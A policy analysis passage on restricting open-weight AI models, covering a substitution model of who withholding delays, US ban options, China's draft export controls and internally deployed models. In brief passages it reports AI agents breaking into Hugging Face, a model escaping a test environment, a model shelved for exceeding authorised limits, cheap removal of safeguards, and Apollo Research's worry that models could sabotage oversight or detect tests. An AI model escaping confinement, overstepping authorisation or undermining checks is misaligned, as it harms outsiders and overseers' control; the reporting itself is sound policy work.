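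UK AISI describes the lag between closed and open models as a window for defenders with access to the best closed models to prepare before similar abilities become available without safeguards. It warns that the past lag does not predict how soon open models will reproduce April's jumps in ability. If the American developer's report about Z.ai is right, an open model did so within about five months, at least for building exploits.

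### Commey's model of who is delayed

*Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) uses a mathematical model to try to work out who gains from the release of an AI model and who loses from a restriction, which a lag between models does not show. It considers three groups: capable attackers such as state agencies, defenders spread across many organisations, and opportunists who would misuse a model only if it were easy to get.

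Suppose a developer withholds a dangerous model. Capable attackers can steal it, distil it, buy access through an intermediary or use a foreign equivalent. Defenders have some of the same options but may lack the money or the legal freedom to use them. Commey assumes that each group finds an adequate substitute at a constant rate, λ. The probability that a group has one after t years is then

1 − e^(−λt)

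At his baseline rate of 0.95 a year, capable attackers wait 1.05 years on average for a substitute and have a 61 per cent chance (1 − e^(−0.95)) of having one after a year. Defenders, at 0.70 a year, wait 1.43 years on average and have a 50 per cent chance. Releasing the model gives it to everyone immediately, which adds the most for the groups least likely to have a substitute otherwise. The figures in the last column below count the model's full usefulness as 1, on the assumption that it is equally useful to each group.

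| Group | Assumed rate per year | Has a substitute after one year if the developer withholds the model | Added by release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capable attackers | 0.95 | 61% | 0.39 |
| Defenders | 0.70 | 50% | 0.50 |
| Opportunists | Close to 0 | Close to 0% | Nearly 1 |

On these numbers, withholding the model hurts defenders more than the capable attackers it is meant to stop. But releasing it gives opportunists nearly the full benefit of the model, because they had no substitute. Whether release does more good than harm depends on how many opportunists there are, how much damage they do and how well defenders use the model.

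The comparison between attackers and defenders assumes that the model is equally useful to both. If it were more than about 28 per cent more useful to attackers, release would help them more than defenders after a year, even though attackers find substitutes faster. In Commey's baseline, the model is about 16 per cent more useful to attackers, so release would still help defenders more.

He compares four policies: keeping the model behind a controlled service, giving it to selected defenders before the public, publishing the weights with safeguards, and publishing them with almost none. Under his baseline assumptions, early access for defenders ranks first, narrowly ahead of open weights with safeguards. He then tries 2,048 other combinations of assumptions. Open weights with safeguards rank first in 43.6 per cent of them, early access for defenders in 31.3 per cent, the controlled service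 in 18.3 per cent and nearly unrestricted weights in 6.8 per cent. Control does best when misuse by opportunists is severe and capable attackers are slow to find substitutes.

Commey chose the rates and ranges for illustration and did not estimate them from data, so these percentages are not probabilities. The controlled service comes out best in 7.7 per cent of cases with narrower ranges and in 32.3 per cent with wider ones. Every policy comes out best under some inputs, so anyone who cites the model in favour of one policy has to justify the inputs.

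Commey's formula is more useful for checking particular plans, such as Z.ai's decision to withhold GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks while vetted security partners examined the model. Under the formula, a head start works only if defenders put protection in place before the public release and before attackers find a substitute. At Commey's baseline rates, defenders need nearly five months on average, so a two-week head start succeeds about 9 per cent of the time. A year would raise that to about 70 per cent. These rates may be wrong for any particular case, but two weeks is very little time for organisations to install fixes.

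The model's main weakness for the American debate is that it assumes each group finds a substitute independently. Commey acknowledges that this assumption excludes shocks that affect every group at once, such as a foreign open-weight release. When Z.ai publishes a model, attackers, defenders and opportunists all get it on the same day. The opportunists' rate is then no longer close to zero, and withholding a comparable American model protects much less than the table suggests.

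### Irreversible releases and removable safeguards

The case for restricting open weights rests on the facts that nobody can recall published weights and that users can often remove the safeguards, so it does not depend on Commey's arithmetic. According to the House committees, removing the safeguards from Z.ai's newest model costs a few thousand dollars in computing. MacCarthy describes a test in which a researcher asked a Chinese model with its safeguards removed how to make poliovirus in order to start a pandemic. The model answered, but MacCarthy does not say whether the answer was correct.

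People have already used open models to do harm. In the autumn of 2026, hackers broke into several of South Korea's largest banks. According to public reports that the House committees cite, they used a Chinese hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model.

Opponents of a ban argue that it would affect only people who comply with it. MacCarthy quotes the journalist Tony Peng, who expects a ban to stop legitimate American companies and researchers from using the models while "bad actors abroad would simply download" them. The Open Source Initiative adds that American security researchers could not examine models that everyone else could still run. In *Banning Open Source AI Would Be A Mistake*, an opinion piece in the Interconnects newsletter, Xu expects restrictions to push the rest of the world towards Chinese models.

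An incident in July 2026 shows what defenders could lose if open-weight models were restricted. AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face's systems, leaving its staff with more than 17,000 recorded actions to analyse. They first tried leading closed models, which refused because the records contained real attack commands. They finished the work by running the open-weight model GLM-5.2 on their own machines, which also kept the records away from outside companies. Commey warns that nobody has compared the models systematically on such work, so one case cannot show how often this happens. A closed model with an emergency mode for verified investigators might have served as well.

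The incident also weakens the assumption that the danger comes mainly from open models, since the attacker was a closed research model running with reduced safeguards.

MacCarthy responds to the argument about compliance that bans on guns and pirated films reduce their use even though some people ignore them. He would outlaw only open models that had failed a safety assessment, and he thinks this would make them as unattractive to ordinary companies as other goods on the dark web. That is plausible, but ordinary companies are not the main worry. The comparison works better for opportunists, many of whom would give up if a model took real effort to find, than for determined attackers, who need only one copy.

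### Whom an American ban could reach

In *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, Khawam (2026) argues that export controls can still work after a model's weights are published, but only if they apply at the right points between development and use. A ban could apply to American developers, companies that host models, or businesses that use them.

American developers are the easiest to regulate because the government knows who they are and could ban a release before the weights become public. The leading ones include Meta, NVIDIA and the start-up Reflection AI. But according to the House committees, the United States has no open-weight model that competes with the Chinese ones on both price and performance, so people can already download most of what a ban on American releases would withhold. The ban would also remove the American alternative to Chinese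 models that the committees want to build. It makes more sense for a future model that is clearly ahead of every foreign one, though a court would still have to decide whether publishing weights is protected speech.

Hosts are the more promising target for regulating large models. Few people can run Kimi K3 themselves, so most rely on a company that does. MacCarthy notes that American law can reach Hugging Face, where people download weights, and cloud companies such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Barring these companies from hosting Kimi K3 would make it much harder to use in the United States, although foreign hosts could still sell access over the internet. The same restriction would have less effect on a model the size of GLM-5.3, which a small company could run on its own equipment.

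Large, cooperative business users are easy to find. Airbnb, the food delivery company DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the programming tool Cursor, told the House committees how they chose their models. Airbnb says it uses a limited number of Chinese models, only through approved American providers, according to Reuters. Such companies would obey a ban, and it would cost them money. Uren reports that American models can cost up to 30 times as much per token through an API. He also cites figures from OpenRouter, where 60 per cent of American token requests in August went to open-weight models, most of them Chinese. OpenRouter handles only part of the market, and its figures leave out companies that run the models privately.

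Even a company that wanted to comply might not know which model it was using. Anysphere built its own programming model on Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5. A customer of such a product would see Anysphere's name, and the House committees warn that a model can pass through several products without anyone disclosing its origin. Inspectors would have to trace the model from supplier to supplier. A disclosure rule would face the same difficulty because a company can't disclose what its suppliers haven't told it.

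The legal tools that officials mentioned in July are poorly suited to these targets. Stout explains that an Entity List designation restricts what Americans may send to a company, but does not stop them from downloading what the company has published. For example, Z.ai was already on the Entity List when it released GLM-5.3, and anyone could still download the model. Designation can also hurt a laboratory by cutting it off from American suppliers, but that affects only its later models.

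The International Emergency Economic Powers Act, the usual basis for sanctions, might also not authorize a direct ban on a free file, because it exempts informational materials. Courts relied on that exemption when they blocked parts of the government's restrictions on TikTok in 2020, but no court has said whether it covers weights. Stout expects restrictions on services and transactions to survive more easily, which again makes hosts and government suppliers the likelier targets. Those restrictions could considerably reduce American businesses' use of Chinese models, but they would not affect copies that attackers already have.

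## China's draft export controls on AI models

American officials can do little about a Chinese model once its weights are public, but the Chinese government could stop their release. On 16 October 2026, China's Ministry of Commerce and Ministry of Science and Technology proposed export controls on the country's largest and most capable models. The Commerce Ministry promised automatic licences for developers who publish their weights, the practice that has made Chinese models popular abroad. It has said little about how the licences would work.

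### A draft catalogue and a registration duty

China has a catalogue of technologies that companies may not export at all or may export only with a licence. ChinaTalk (2026), a newsletter on Chinese technology, notes that recent additions have mostly concerned industries that China dominates, such as rare earths, magnets and battery materials. The ministries' Announcement 48 would add 40 technologies, 23 in AI and the rest in biomedicine and solar power. *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026), an analysis by the Beijing law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal, reports that the ministries would ban exports of six of the AI technologies and require licences for the other 17.

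According to Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026), China's draft controls would ban the export of AI systems that generate malicious code and alter it to avoid detection, if they meet certain thresholds and could attack critical infrastructure, defence or core government systems. The draft would also ban the export of high-performance AI agents for such sensitive settings, and of models trained on "core data", the state's most sensitive category of data. Exporting the core technology of large models would require a licence, as would exporting some AI tools for finding software flaws.

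The public could comment until 15 November. No final catalogue seems to have appeared by early December. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026), published on 3 December, still calls the announcement a consultation draft, though the law firm may have written the article weeks earlier.

Since 16 October, the announcement has required companies to register exports of the listed technologies with the Commerce Ministry in advance. This requirement also covers exports already under way and lasts until the final catalogue takes effect. etnet's *《中國要聞》商務部、科技部：擬禁止、限制出口人工智能、生物醫藥、光伏三個領域40項技術* (2026) lists the situations that require registration: transferring ownership of a technology abroad, licensing it for use abroad, letting a foreign party become its owner or controller, and anything else the ministry names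 later. The company reports who will receive the technology, where, for what purpose and at what expected price.

Registration differs from licensing because the technologies on the draft list are not yet restricted. ChinaTalk found no registration requirement in earlier revisions of the catalogue and thinks the Chinese government wants better data before it decides what to license. In its 2025 rule, the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) instead wrote a complete licensing system for model weights but never collected an application under it.

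### Three tests for large models

A large model's core technology would need a licence if the model used at least 10²⁶ operations in training, had at least two trillion parameters, or ranked among the world's top ten.

The draft's compute threshold is 10²⁶ operations, the same as the American rule's. ChinaTalk cites Epoch AI's estimate that, as of October, the largest Chinese training runs had used about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, a fifth of the threshold. Chinese developers have less computing power than American ones, and many of them reduce the computation they need with a design called mixture of experts, which uses only some of a model's parameters for each token. By the formula that BIS used, Kimi K3, which uses 104 billion parameters per token, would have to train on about 160 trillion tokens to reach the threshold. If it used all its parameters for every token, it would reach the threshold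 after about 6 trillion.

The parameter test covers these models because it counts all the weights. ChinaTalk lists four Chinese models above two trillion parameters: Kimi K3, ERNIE 5.0 and two versions of Alibaba's Qwen 3.8. DeepSeek and Z.ai have models near or above one trillion and might exceed two trillion with their next releases. Alibaba said in September that it planned models of 5 to 10 trillion parameters, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026). But a company planning a model with 2.1 trillion parameters could avoid the test by building one with 1.9 trillion, probably with little loss of ability.

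A model's size is also a poor guide to how dangerous it is. Z.ai delayed publishing the weights of GLM-5.3 because the model was so good at hacking, yet GLM-5.3 has 320 billion parameters, less than a sixth of the threshold.

The ranking test could catch a small model like GLM-5.3. The test refers to public evaluations by "mainstream" Chinese and foreign testing organisations and large industrial platforms, which may rank models by overall performance, specialised abilities, worldwide usage, safety, training efficiency or other measures. The ministries name no ranking body, and existing rankings often disagree because they use different tests. ChinaTalk reads the wording as covering any model that makes the top ten on any one measure. On that reading, one organisation's rankings on the five named measures could cover up to 50 models. A cheap model might qualify because it is widely used or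 was trained efficiently, even if stronger models were widely available.

Unlike a fixed number, this test needs no revision as models improve. But a developer can't be sure of the result before release, because outsiders have to test a model before they can rank it. If the developer publishes the weights on the first day, anyone abroad can already have them before the model is ranked. The test would work better for a release like Kimi K3's, in which Moonshot AI offered the hosted model eleven days before the weights.

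Models can also need a licence because of their training data. One entry covers models trained on "important data", which Chinese regulators define as information whose leak might endanger national security, the economy, social stability or public safety. The Straits Times describes the data and parameter tests as parts of one condition, but Jincheng Tongda & Neal treat them as separate entries. A model is exempt from the data entry if important data made up no more than 0.1 per cent of its training data and the developer meets several other conditions, or if the data was lawfully public. Otherwise the weights need a licence even if the data never leaves China. The American rule had no equivalent, since BIS was concerned with a model's capabilities rather than its training data.

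### What would count as an export

The Commerce Ministry answered questions about the draft on the day of the announcement, and IT之家's *商务部回应《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》拟增列人工智能等技术* (2026) reproduces the answers in full. The ministry's main criterion is whether restricted technology moves from China to a place abroad. The table shows how this criterion applies to a model that would need a licence.

| What the developer does | Proposed treatment |
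|---|---|
| Sells access through an API, app or website | Outside the control |
| Puts a lightweight version on users' own devices | Outside the control |
| Runs the model in its own cloud abroad | Export, with automatic licensing available |
| Gives a foreign customer the weights to run | Export, with an ordinary licence |
| Publishes new weights as open source | Automatic licensing |
| Shares technology that is already public | Outside the control |

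The ministry exempts hosted services. BIS did the same in 2025, but Lutnick's order on Anthropic's models had no such exemption. Foreign laboratories can therefore distil restricted Chinese models by training on their outputs. The ministry stated the exemption only for models that need a licence, and has not said whether developers could offer foreigners hosted access to a model whose export is banned.

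The proposed control also covers more than the American one. Besides weights, it includes copies of the model saved at important stages of training, source code, architecture, and methods for training a model or running it faster. ChinaTalk notes that Chinese developers usually keep their training data and code private even when they publish the weights.

The exemption for lightweight versions needs a clearer boundary. Putting a model on a customer's phone or computer gives the customer a file of weights, just as an ordinary export does. Jincheng Tongda & Neal warn that the ministry has not defined lightweight versions and that calling something a device model may not be enough. A compressed model that fits on a phone is presumably exempt, but it is less clear whether one that needs an office server is too.

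### Publishing new weights for the first time

Unpublished weights do not qualify for the exclusion for public technology, so a developer who wants to release a new restricted model has to rely on the promised automatic licensing. The ministry says it will basically clear such exports as soon as companies report them, so the developer apparently has to apply but can expect quick approval.

The ordinary procedure would take much longer. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer explains that a company must get a letter of intent from local officials, who have 30 working days to decide, before it starts serious negotiations with a foreign customer. After signing a contract, the company applies for the licence, which can take another 15 working days. Together the two stages can take nine weeks, a serious delay when open models are only four to seven months behind closed ones. The procedure also depends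 on having a customer and a contract, and a public release has neither.

It is unclear whether officials could refuse or delay an automatic licence, and whether a model with banned hacking abilities could get one. *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (Shivam, 2026) cites Alex Colville of the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, who is unsure what immediate clearance would mean in practice. Colville also thinks the new requirements could delay or prevent partnerships between Chinese developers and foreign cloud companies. Akin says the ministry has not released all the details.

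The registration duty is nearly as vague on this point. An open licence allows people abroad to use a technology, which fits one of the listed situations. The registration form also has a space for exports made without a contract, which may refer to open-source releases, according to ChinaTalk. But companies have to judge for themselves whether the duty applies.

It is also unclear whether publishing a research paper would require a licence. An architecture or training method is free from control once it appears in a paper, but when the ministry promised automatic licensing, it mentioned open-source releases and not first publication in a journal. The US State Department once demanded a licence for Bernstein's paper on encryption. Chinese officials may not intend to do the same, but a cautious company might still hold a paper back until they say so.

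### What developers did after the announcement

Ding and Anderson reported in Bloomberg in November 2026 that Alibaba had introduced its latest Qwen flagship without releasing the weights. Tencent had reduced the hacking abilities of its Hy4 model before release, and Moonshot AI had done the same with Kimi K3.1 Pro. Ding and Anderson linked these decisions to the proposed export ban on AI hacking tools.

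Alibaba's decision is the only one of the three that fits the secrecy claim, but it is weak evidence that the draft caused the change because the company had other reasons. It had already kept the weights of some flagships private in 2025, including Qwen2.5-Max and Qwen3-Max, long before the draft. Free downloads also compete with a company's paid service, and the lost sales matter more as models become more expensive to train. The draft may have added a small incentive, since selling access requires no licence while publishing weights requires at least an automatic one.

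Tencent and Moonshot AI changed what their models can do rather than hiding them, and both had safety reasons. Security researchers had just reported that hackers used a DeepSeek model against organisations in 14 countries, and Kimi K3 had broken out of a test environment at the UK's AI Security Institute. Tencent's chief AI scientist, Yao Shunyu, said in November that models' hacking skills, and soon their biological ones, would become capable of real harm. Z.ai had held back GLM-5.3 for security work in August, two months before the announcement.

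If the draft did influence the two companies, the effect resembles the weakening of American software under the 40-bit limit more than a move into secrecy. Many American companies sold one weak version everywhere, and a Chinese developer might similarly remove an ability from every copy of a model to publish the weights without a dispute. Removing an ability is less harmful than weakening encryption, which left ordinary users exposed. Defenders may still lose something, although Ding and Anderson report that the new models are better at defence.

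Some evidence points the other way. On 22 October Yuyuan Tantian, an online outlet of China's state broadcaster, said that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered without difficulty and completed open-source releases and overseas licensing. etnet's *【ＡＩ】玉淵譚天：DeepSeek及MiniMax已完成開源和海外授權使用* (2026), which relays the report, names no models. If the report is accurate, two leading developers kept publishing or licensing their technology within a week of the new duty, and officials accepted registration for at least some of this activity. But the state broadcaster had an interest in reassuring foreign customers, and nobody has independently confirmed its account. Easy registration in October is also weak evidence of how officials will treat licence applications once the catalogue is final.

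According to etnet, officials began preparing the revision in the first half of 2026 and consulted leading companies, whose objections led to changes. Some developers therefore knew controls were coming when they planned their summer releases, which further weakens any comparison of behaviour before and after 16 October. Moonshot AI published Kimi K3's weights in July, while officials were working on a draft whose parameter test the model would meet.

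ChinaTalk points out that developers have an incentive to rush out models above the thresholds before the rule becomes final, because technology that is already public stays exempt. The strength of this incentive depends on how much developers trust the promise of automatic licences. A company that expects immediate clearance has little reason to hurry or to close its models, but one that expects delays might publish everything it can before the deadline and much less afterwards. A burst of releases in late 2026 would then make the industry look more open than it will be under the final rule.

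The draft also responds to companies that relocate. Manus, a Chinese start-up that makes AI agents, had moved to Singapore before Meta agreed to buy it in December 2025. Chinese authorities reviewed the deal, and the companies had to undo it. ChinaTalk thinks a similar sale would need an export licence in future, and that moving a company's headquarters would not exempt it. The draft can't have caused Manus's move, which came first, but officials evidently want to make such moves less useful.

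### What Beijing might want

The Commerce Ministry describes the revision as routine, aimed at no particular country and necessary for safety. It says malicious groups might use AI hacking tools against critical infrastructure and government systems. Outside analysts suggest three aims: protecting intellectual property, protecting the state and gaining bargaining power. The draft could serve all three, since it covers many technologies.

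Protecting intellectual property best explains the controls on unpublished code and training methods. A foreign competitor could learn more from these than from the weights, and automatic licensing does little for a company that wants to sell the code or methods privately. ChinaTalk classes the entries on large models and chip design mainly as intellectual property protection, but notes that Xi Jinping called such protection a matter of national security in a 2020 speech.

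The bans on malicious code and on models trained on core data fit the security aim, but the general treatment of open weights fits it poorly. If Beijing mainly wanted to keep dangerous models from criminals and terrorists, it would not promise nearly immediate licences to publish them to everyone. The promise makes sense if officials think that most large models are not dangerous in this way and plan to control the dangerous ones through the separate entries on hacking. Telling the two apart would be as hard for them as it was for the negotiators of the Wassenaar control.

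Several analysts emphasise bargaining power. Ryan Etzcorn of Ankura China Advisors told The Straits Times that Beijing was signalling it would not stay passive despite steadier relations with the West. In *China moves to curb tech exports, including AI, citing national security risks*, an Associated Press report carried by Boston 25 News, Lian Jye Su of the research firm Omdia calls the draft a response to Western countries' demands for control over key technologies. China set a precedent in 2020 by adding algorithms to the catalogue after the Trump administration threatened to ban TikTok unless its Chinese owner sold the American business. This gave Beijing a say in any sale.

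Weights give China less bargaining power than rare earths do, because a company that has downloaded a model can keep using it indefinitely, while a factory that loses its supplier runs out of magnets. Beijing could threaten only to withhold future models, which matters most to customers who need the newest ones. The ministry also offers easier exports to members of the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China proposed in 2025. This resembles the American rule's preference for companies in 18 places, and it would let Beijing reward governments that join.

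### If both main producers restricted their models

The foreign equivalent of a restricted American model has usually been a Chinese one. If Beijing also withheld its best weights, the foreign-availability objection would weaken, and controls on American closed models could last longer. Under the 2025 American rule, for example, more American models would have stayed subject to controls if Chinese developers had released fewer strong models.

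Neither the United States nor China currently withholds open weights in this way. BIS abandoned its control on closed weights in May 2025, the White House left open-weight models out of its safety reviews, and the Chinese draft would license open releases automatically. Both governments have considered controlling models while trying to keep foreign customers for their own industries. If one country alone imposed strict limits, the other's industry would gain customers, so both governments have a reason not to restrict open releases.

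The two governments could also aim their controls at each other or at terrorists and criminals. American officials worry mainly about China's armed forces and companies, and Chinese officials have similar worries about America. Each country can train its own models, so withholding weights delays the other by some months at most. Terrorists and criminals, whom both governments also fear, can't train a leading model and depend on what others publish. A joint limit on releasing models with exceptional hacking or biological abilities would affect these groups most. The Chinese ministry says it favours talks on the spread of AI technology, and the Associated Press reports that the two governments were making progress on AI safety when the draft appeared. The governments have not agreed on any common limit on weights.

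Nuclear export controls also had large gaps until the suppliers agreed on a common list of dual-use goods in 1992. Two governments might agree more easily than the nuclear suppliers did, but they would not control the whole supply of AI models. Mistral AI in France and TII in the United Arab Emirates also publish weights. Shivam describes an NVIDIA coalition, formed in March 2026, in which Mistral AI, India's Sarvam and several American companies develop open models together. If these developers are a year behind the best Chinese open models, Chinese restrictions would delay the release of comparable open models by roughly a year, but would not remove models people have already downloaded.

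Much of the harm would fall on customers in other countries. Indian companies that build on DeepSeek or Qwen can keep their existing copies, but they can't count on getting the next version. After the June 2026 order, they can't count on American models either. Restrictions by both countries would give these customers a strong reason to pay a supplier in a third country, as banks once paid Brokat for encryption. That supplier would first have to train comparable models, so the restrictions might remain effective for some time.

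## Models kept inside companies, and whether regulation is the cause

The secrecy claim is hardest to test for models a company uses but never releases, because outsiders usually learn about them only from the company. In 2025 and 2026, Meta and OpenAI both held back models they might have released. They mostly gave safety or security as the reason, and no American or European law forbade them to publish weights.

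### From a costly rule to a hidden model

In its full form, the secrecy claim has five steps:

1. A rule makes it more expensive or legally risky to release a model.
2. The developer stops publishing weights.
3. It stops explaining how it makes its models.
4. It stops revealing that some models exist.
5. Outsiders can no longer see what risks the models pose.

A law can have the first effect without mentioning open models. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025) argues that closed developers can comply more easily with export controls, licensing and liability for misuse, because they control who uses their models. An open developer might be held liable for what strangers do with a file it can't take back. The article adds that compute thresholds create a "regulatory cliff", because the developer of an open model that exceeds one faces uncertain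 liability and has no clear way to comply.

This is a sound argument about incentives, but the article names no developer that withheld a model because of such a rule. It also lists bills in Congress and several states that would have restricted open release or made developers liable for misuse. A cautious company might respond to a bill that never passes, so the lack of a law in force does not quite rule out regulation as a cause.

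The evidence that regulation causes secrecy gets weaker from withheld weights to private methods to hidden models. Alibaba withheld the weights of its latest flagship after China announced its draft controls, but it had withheld others before. Developers often keep their methods private for commercial reasons, even when they publish weights. There is no well-documented case of a company hiding a model's existence because of a rule on release, although a successfully hidden model would not appear in the public record.

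The fifth step doesn't depend on the fourth. When a developer withholds a model's weights, outside researchers can no longer examine the model directly. How much they can still learn about it depends on what the developer tells them.

### Gomes on where users would go

Gomes expects restrictions on open weights to push users towards foreign providers and unsupervised tools if governments offer no supervised alternative. Countries that can't train their own models would also depend more on foreign cloud companies. He thinks a government that restricts open weights could see more of this activity if it also subsidised access to monitored cloud services. But he would prefer open weights, with safeguards built into the chips that run them.

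He accepts that restrictions can reduce real risks, especially from extreme capabilities, and argues only that displacement may cancel the gain.

Much of Gomes's evidence concerns other subjects. In December 2025 the US Justice Department announced that it had broken up a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of NVIDIA chips. The case shows that buyers will evade controls on something they badly want, but people can get a published model without smuggling. Gomes also cites a survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders about staff using public AI tools that their employers had banned. An employee who breaks an office rule risks much less than a company that breaks a national law. Public AI tools are also typically hosted services, whose providers can watch for misuse.

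His evidence on weights is that Hugging Face hosted more than two million public models by 2025 and that free programs let people run compressed models on ordinary computers. But downloading weights was generally legal during that time, so this evidence can't show how people would react to a restriction.

Gomes's starting point is also a problem, because someone running a downloaded model at home is already unsupervised. If a government restricted open weights, some of these users would presumably switch to hosted services, where supervision is better. Others would keep their copies or download new ones from abroad, and would be no less supervised than before. His argument fits best for businesses that rent open models from a domestic host, because a government can inspect that host and would lose this oversight of customers who moved to a foreign one.

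### Meta's closed model and its open successor

Meta is the obvious test of the secrecy claim because it had done more than any other American company to make open weights normal. In July 2025 its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote in *Personal Superintelligence* that very capable AI would raise "novel safety concerns" and that Meta would have to be careful about what it opened. On 8 April 2026 Meta released Muse Spark without its weights. Outside companies could use the model only if Meta chose them for a private preview, an arrangement Fortune (2026) called more proprietary than rivals' paid models. Bloomberg Government's *Meta Debuts First AI Model From New Superintelligence Group* (2026) reported that Meta also kept the design and code private, so it took the second and third steps together.

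Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, later gave safety as the reason for closing the model. Telecomlive's *Meta’s highest paid employee Alexandr Wang ‘admits’ the company’s previous AI policy* reports that he told Bloomberg the model had "triggered some high risk areas" early in training, particularly biological ones. The Next Web (2026) considered competition the more candid explanation, because a company trying to catch up has reason to keep its technical advances from rivals. Both motives could be real, but closing the model also protected Meta's investment, so a sceptic can fairly doubt that safety alone decided it.

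Regulation is a weaker explanation for the decision. The 2025 American rule exempted published weights, and the government had stopped enforcing it 11 months before Muse Spark appeared. The European Union's AI Act did not forbid open release either. TechCentral.ie's *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* notes that the act excuses open-source models from some documentation duties, unless they pose a systemic risk. A developer of a very large model would lose that exemption, but keeping the weights private would not free it from the act's duties.

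Meta then partly reversed course. On 10 August it released Muse Glimmer, a family of open models distilled from Muse Spark and small enough to run on a laptop, as Nolan reports in *Meta embraces open-source AI models again* (2026). On 15 October it released an open-weight Muse Spark with 816 billion parameters, which can run on two Apple desktop computers, according to CNA's *Meta releases open-weight Muse Spark model for coding, agentic tasks*. Mint's *Meta wants to challenge China’s AI dominance* (2026) says Meta gave this version extra safety training because users can modify open models.

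The open Muse Spark came about six months after the closed one. By October Meta also had a more advanced model, Muse Wonder, which it kept closed without publishing any performance data. Wang said Meta generally doesn't open its most advanced technology, for security and performance reasons. OpenAI did something similar in August 2025, when it released an open model two days before GPT-5, its stronger closed model. AI Frontiers describes this as an unspoken agreement among companies to open older abilities and keep the newest closed.

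American policy may have encouraged Meta's return to openness. On 4 August, six days before Muse Glimmer appeared, the White House exempted open models from its safety reviews. But Meta must have been preparing the model for longer than that, and Zuckerberg had already made the case for American open-source AI in an article in July. He did ask Washington to remove hurdles for American open models, though one of the disadvantages he listed, access to training data, affects closed developers too.

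### OpenAI's limited and cancelled releases

OpenAI had long kept the weights of its leading models private, so its decisions in 2026 were about who could use its hosted models. The clearest case of government influence came in June, when OpenAI first offered GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners because officials had asked it to. Their request was about access to the model and was not based on any law on weights.

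In September OpenAI said it would release its Astra model but limit the strongest cybersecurity abilities to a smaller group of testers, according to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse Spark 1.3 as personal agent work continues* (2026). Later that month it shelved the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. The model had not reliably stayed within what it was authorised to do, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*.

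Profit is a weaker explanation here than for Muse Spark, because keeping weights private protects a company's sales, while cancelling a hosted model loses them. OpenAI may still have been protecting its reputation, or trying to avoid an order like the one Anthropic received in June. A company could fear such an order even if no rule restricted open release.

On 6 October OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts by a model it had not released. Many included proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, so mathematicians could verify those results without access to the model. OpenAI warned that the others might contain errors, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released*. The public could learn from the manuscripts that the model existed and was very good at mathematics, but not how well it could hack or whether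 it obeyed instructions.

Companies also normally wait between finishing a model and releasing it, because safety testing takes time. The manuscripts would support the secrecy claim only if a rule had stopped OpenAI from releasing the model when it was ready to.

### What internal deployment hides

Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, examined how developers use their unreleased models in *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025). It was most concerned about companies using their best models to do AI research. A model that writes code and runs experiments helps build a stronger successor, which then does more of the work on the next one. If the company released none of them, the public would see only an older product while the company's internal models became far more capable.

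Apollo Research identifies two main dangers. A model with aims of its own could use its wide access to interfere with the systems its developer uses to build and check the next model. Or the company could gain so much economic or political power that governments could no longer restrain it, before anyone outside had time to object. Apollo Research does not claim that either has happened. It recommends that companies set rules for who may use an internal model and for what, watch for deceptive behaviour, and tell selected officials about abilities they are not ready to publish.

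A model without public users can still harm outsiders, as happened when OpenAI's test agents broke into Hugging Face. Hugging Face noticed that attack, but if a model quietly sabotaged its developer's own research, there would be no outside victim to report it.

Outside testing matters more as models become harder to assess. Bengio and colleagues found that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so dangerous abilities can go unnoticed before release. An internal model also has no outside users to find what its developer missed.

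Zuckerberg said it is "quite dangerous" for rivals to train advanced models and not release them, according to The Next Web's *Zuckerberg tells Sources labs holding back AI models is ‘quite dangerous’*. He also admitted that Meta does some closed work. He wants wide access so that everyone can use AI to defend their own systems. But releasing a model that doesn't stay within its limits would spread that problem to more users, and OpenAI gave up a release for that reason. Companies could be required to report such a model to officials without having to release it.

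### What disclosure laws require

Bengio and colleagues counted 12 companies that published or updated safety frameworks in 2025. These frameworks describe how a company plans to manage risks as its models improve. Most such measures were voluntary, but a few governments had begun to make some of them law. The table shows what three sets of rules require for models the public can't use.

| Rule | Who must comply | What it requires about unreleased models | Who gets the information |
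|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, with the fullest duties for those with revenue above $500 million | A plan for managing catastrophic risks from internal use and for protecting unreleased weights, plus regular summaries of internal risk assessments | The public gets the plan, and a state emergency office gets the summaries |
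| New York's RAISE Act, as amended, from January 2027 | Much the same developers | Similar duties, and a report within 72 hours of a serious safety incident | The public and a new state office |
| The European Union's code of practice | Companies that sign it, with the safety chapter aimed at models that pose a systemic risk | Risk assessment during development and protection of the weights, with a full report due by the time the model goes on the market | Mainly the European Commission's AI Office |

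California's law comes closest to addressing the claim that regulation pushes development into secrecy. It requires large developers to assess catastrophic risks from their own use of their models and to send the state a summary every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they set. Developers can comply while keeping the weights private. However, they do not have to announce internal models to the public, and the summaries are exempt from public records requests, so the state might know about a danger that independent researchers do not.

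The European code is voluntary, but the AI Act behind it is binding. TechCentral.ie reports that Meta refused to sign the code, and that the Commission can fine a company up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover for breaking the act. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of passing 10²⁵ training operations, or of learning that a model will pass that number. This notice could alert officials before a release. But the act mainly regulates models on the European market, so a company might argue that it doesn't cover a model used only for the company's own research.

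*Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) identifies three weaknesses in such rules. Their definitions may leave out internal systems, one-time assessments miss later changes to a system, and regulators know much less than the companies they oversee. The third is the hardest to fix because developers write the reports under all three rules, and an official who doesn't know a model exists can't easily ask why its assessment is missing.

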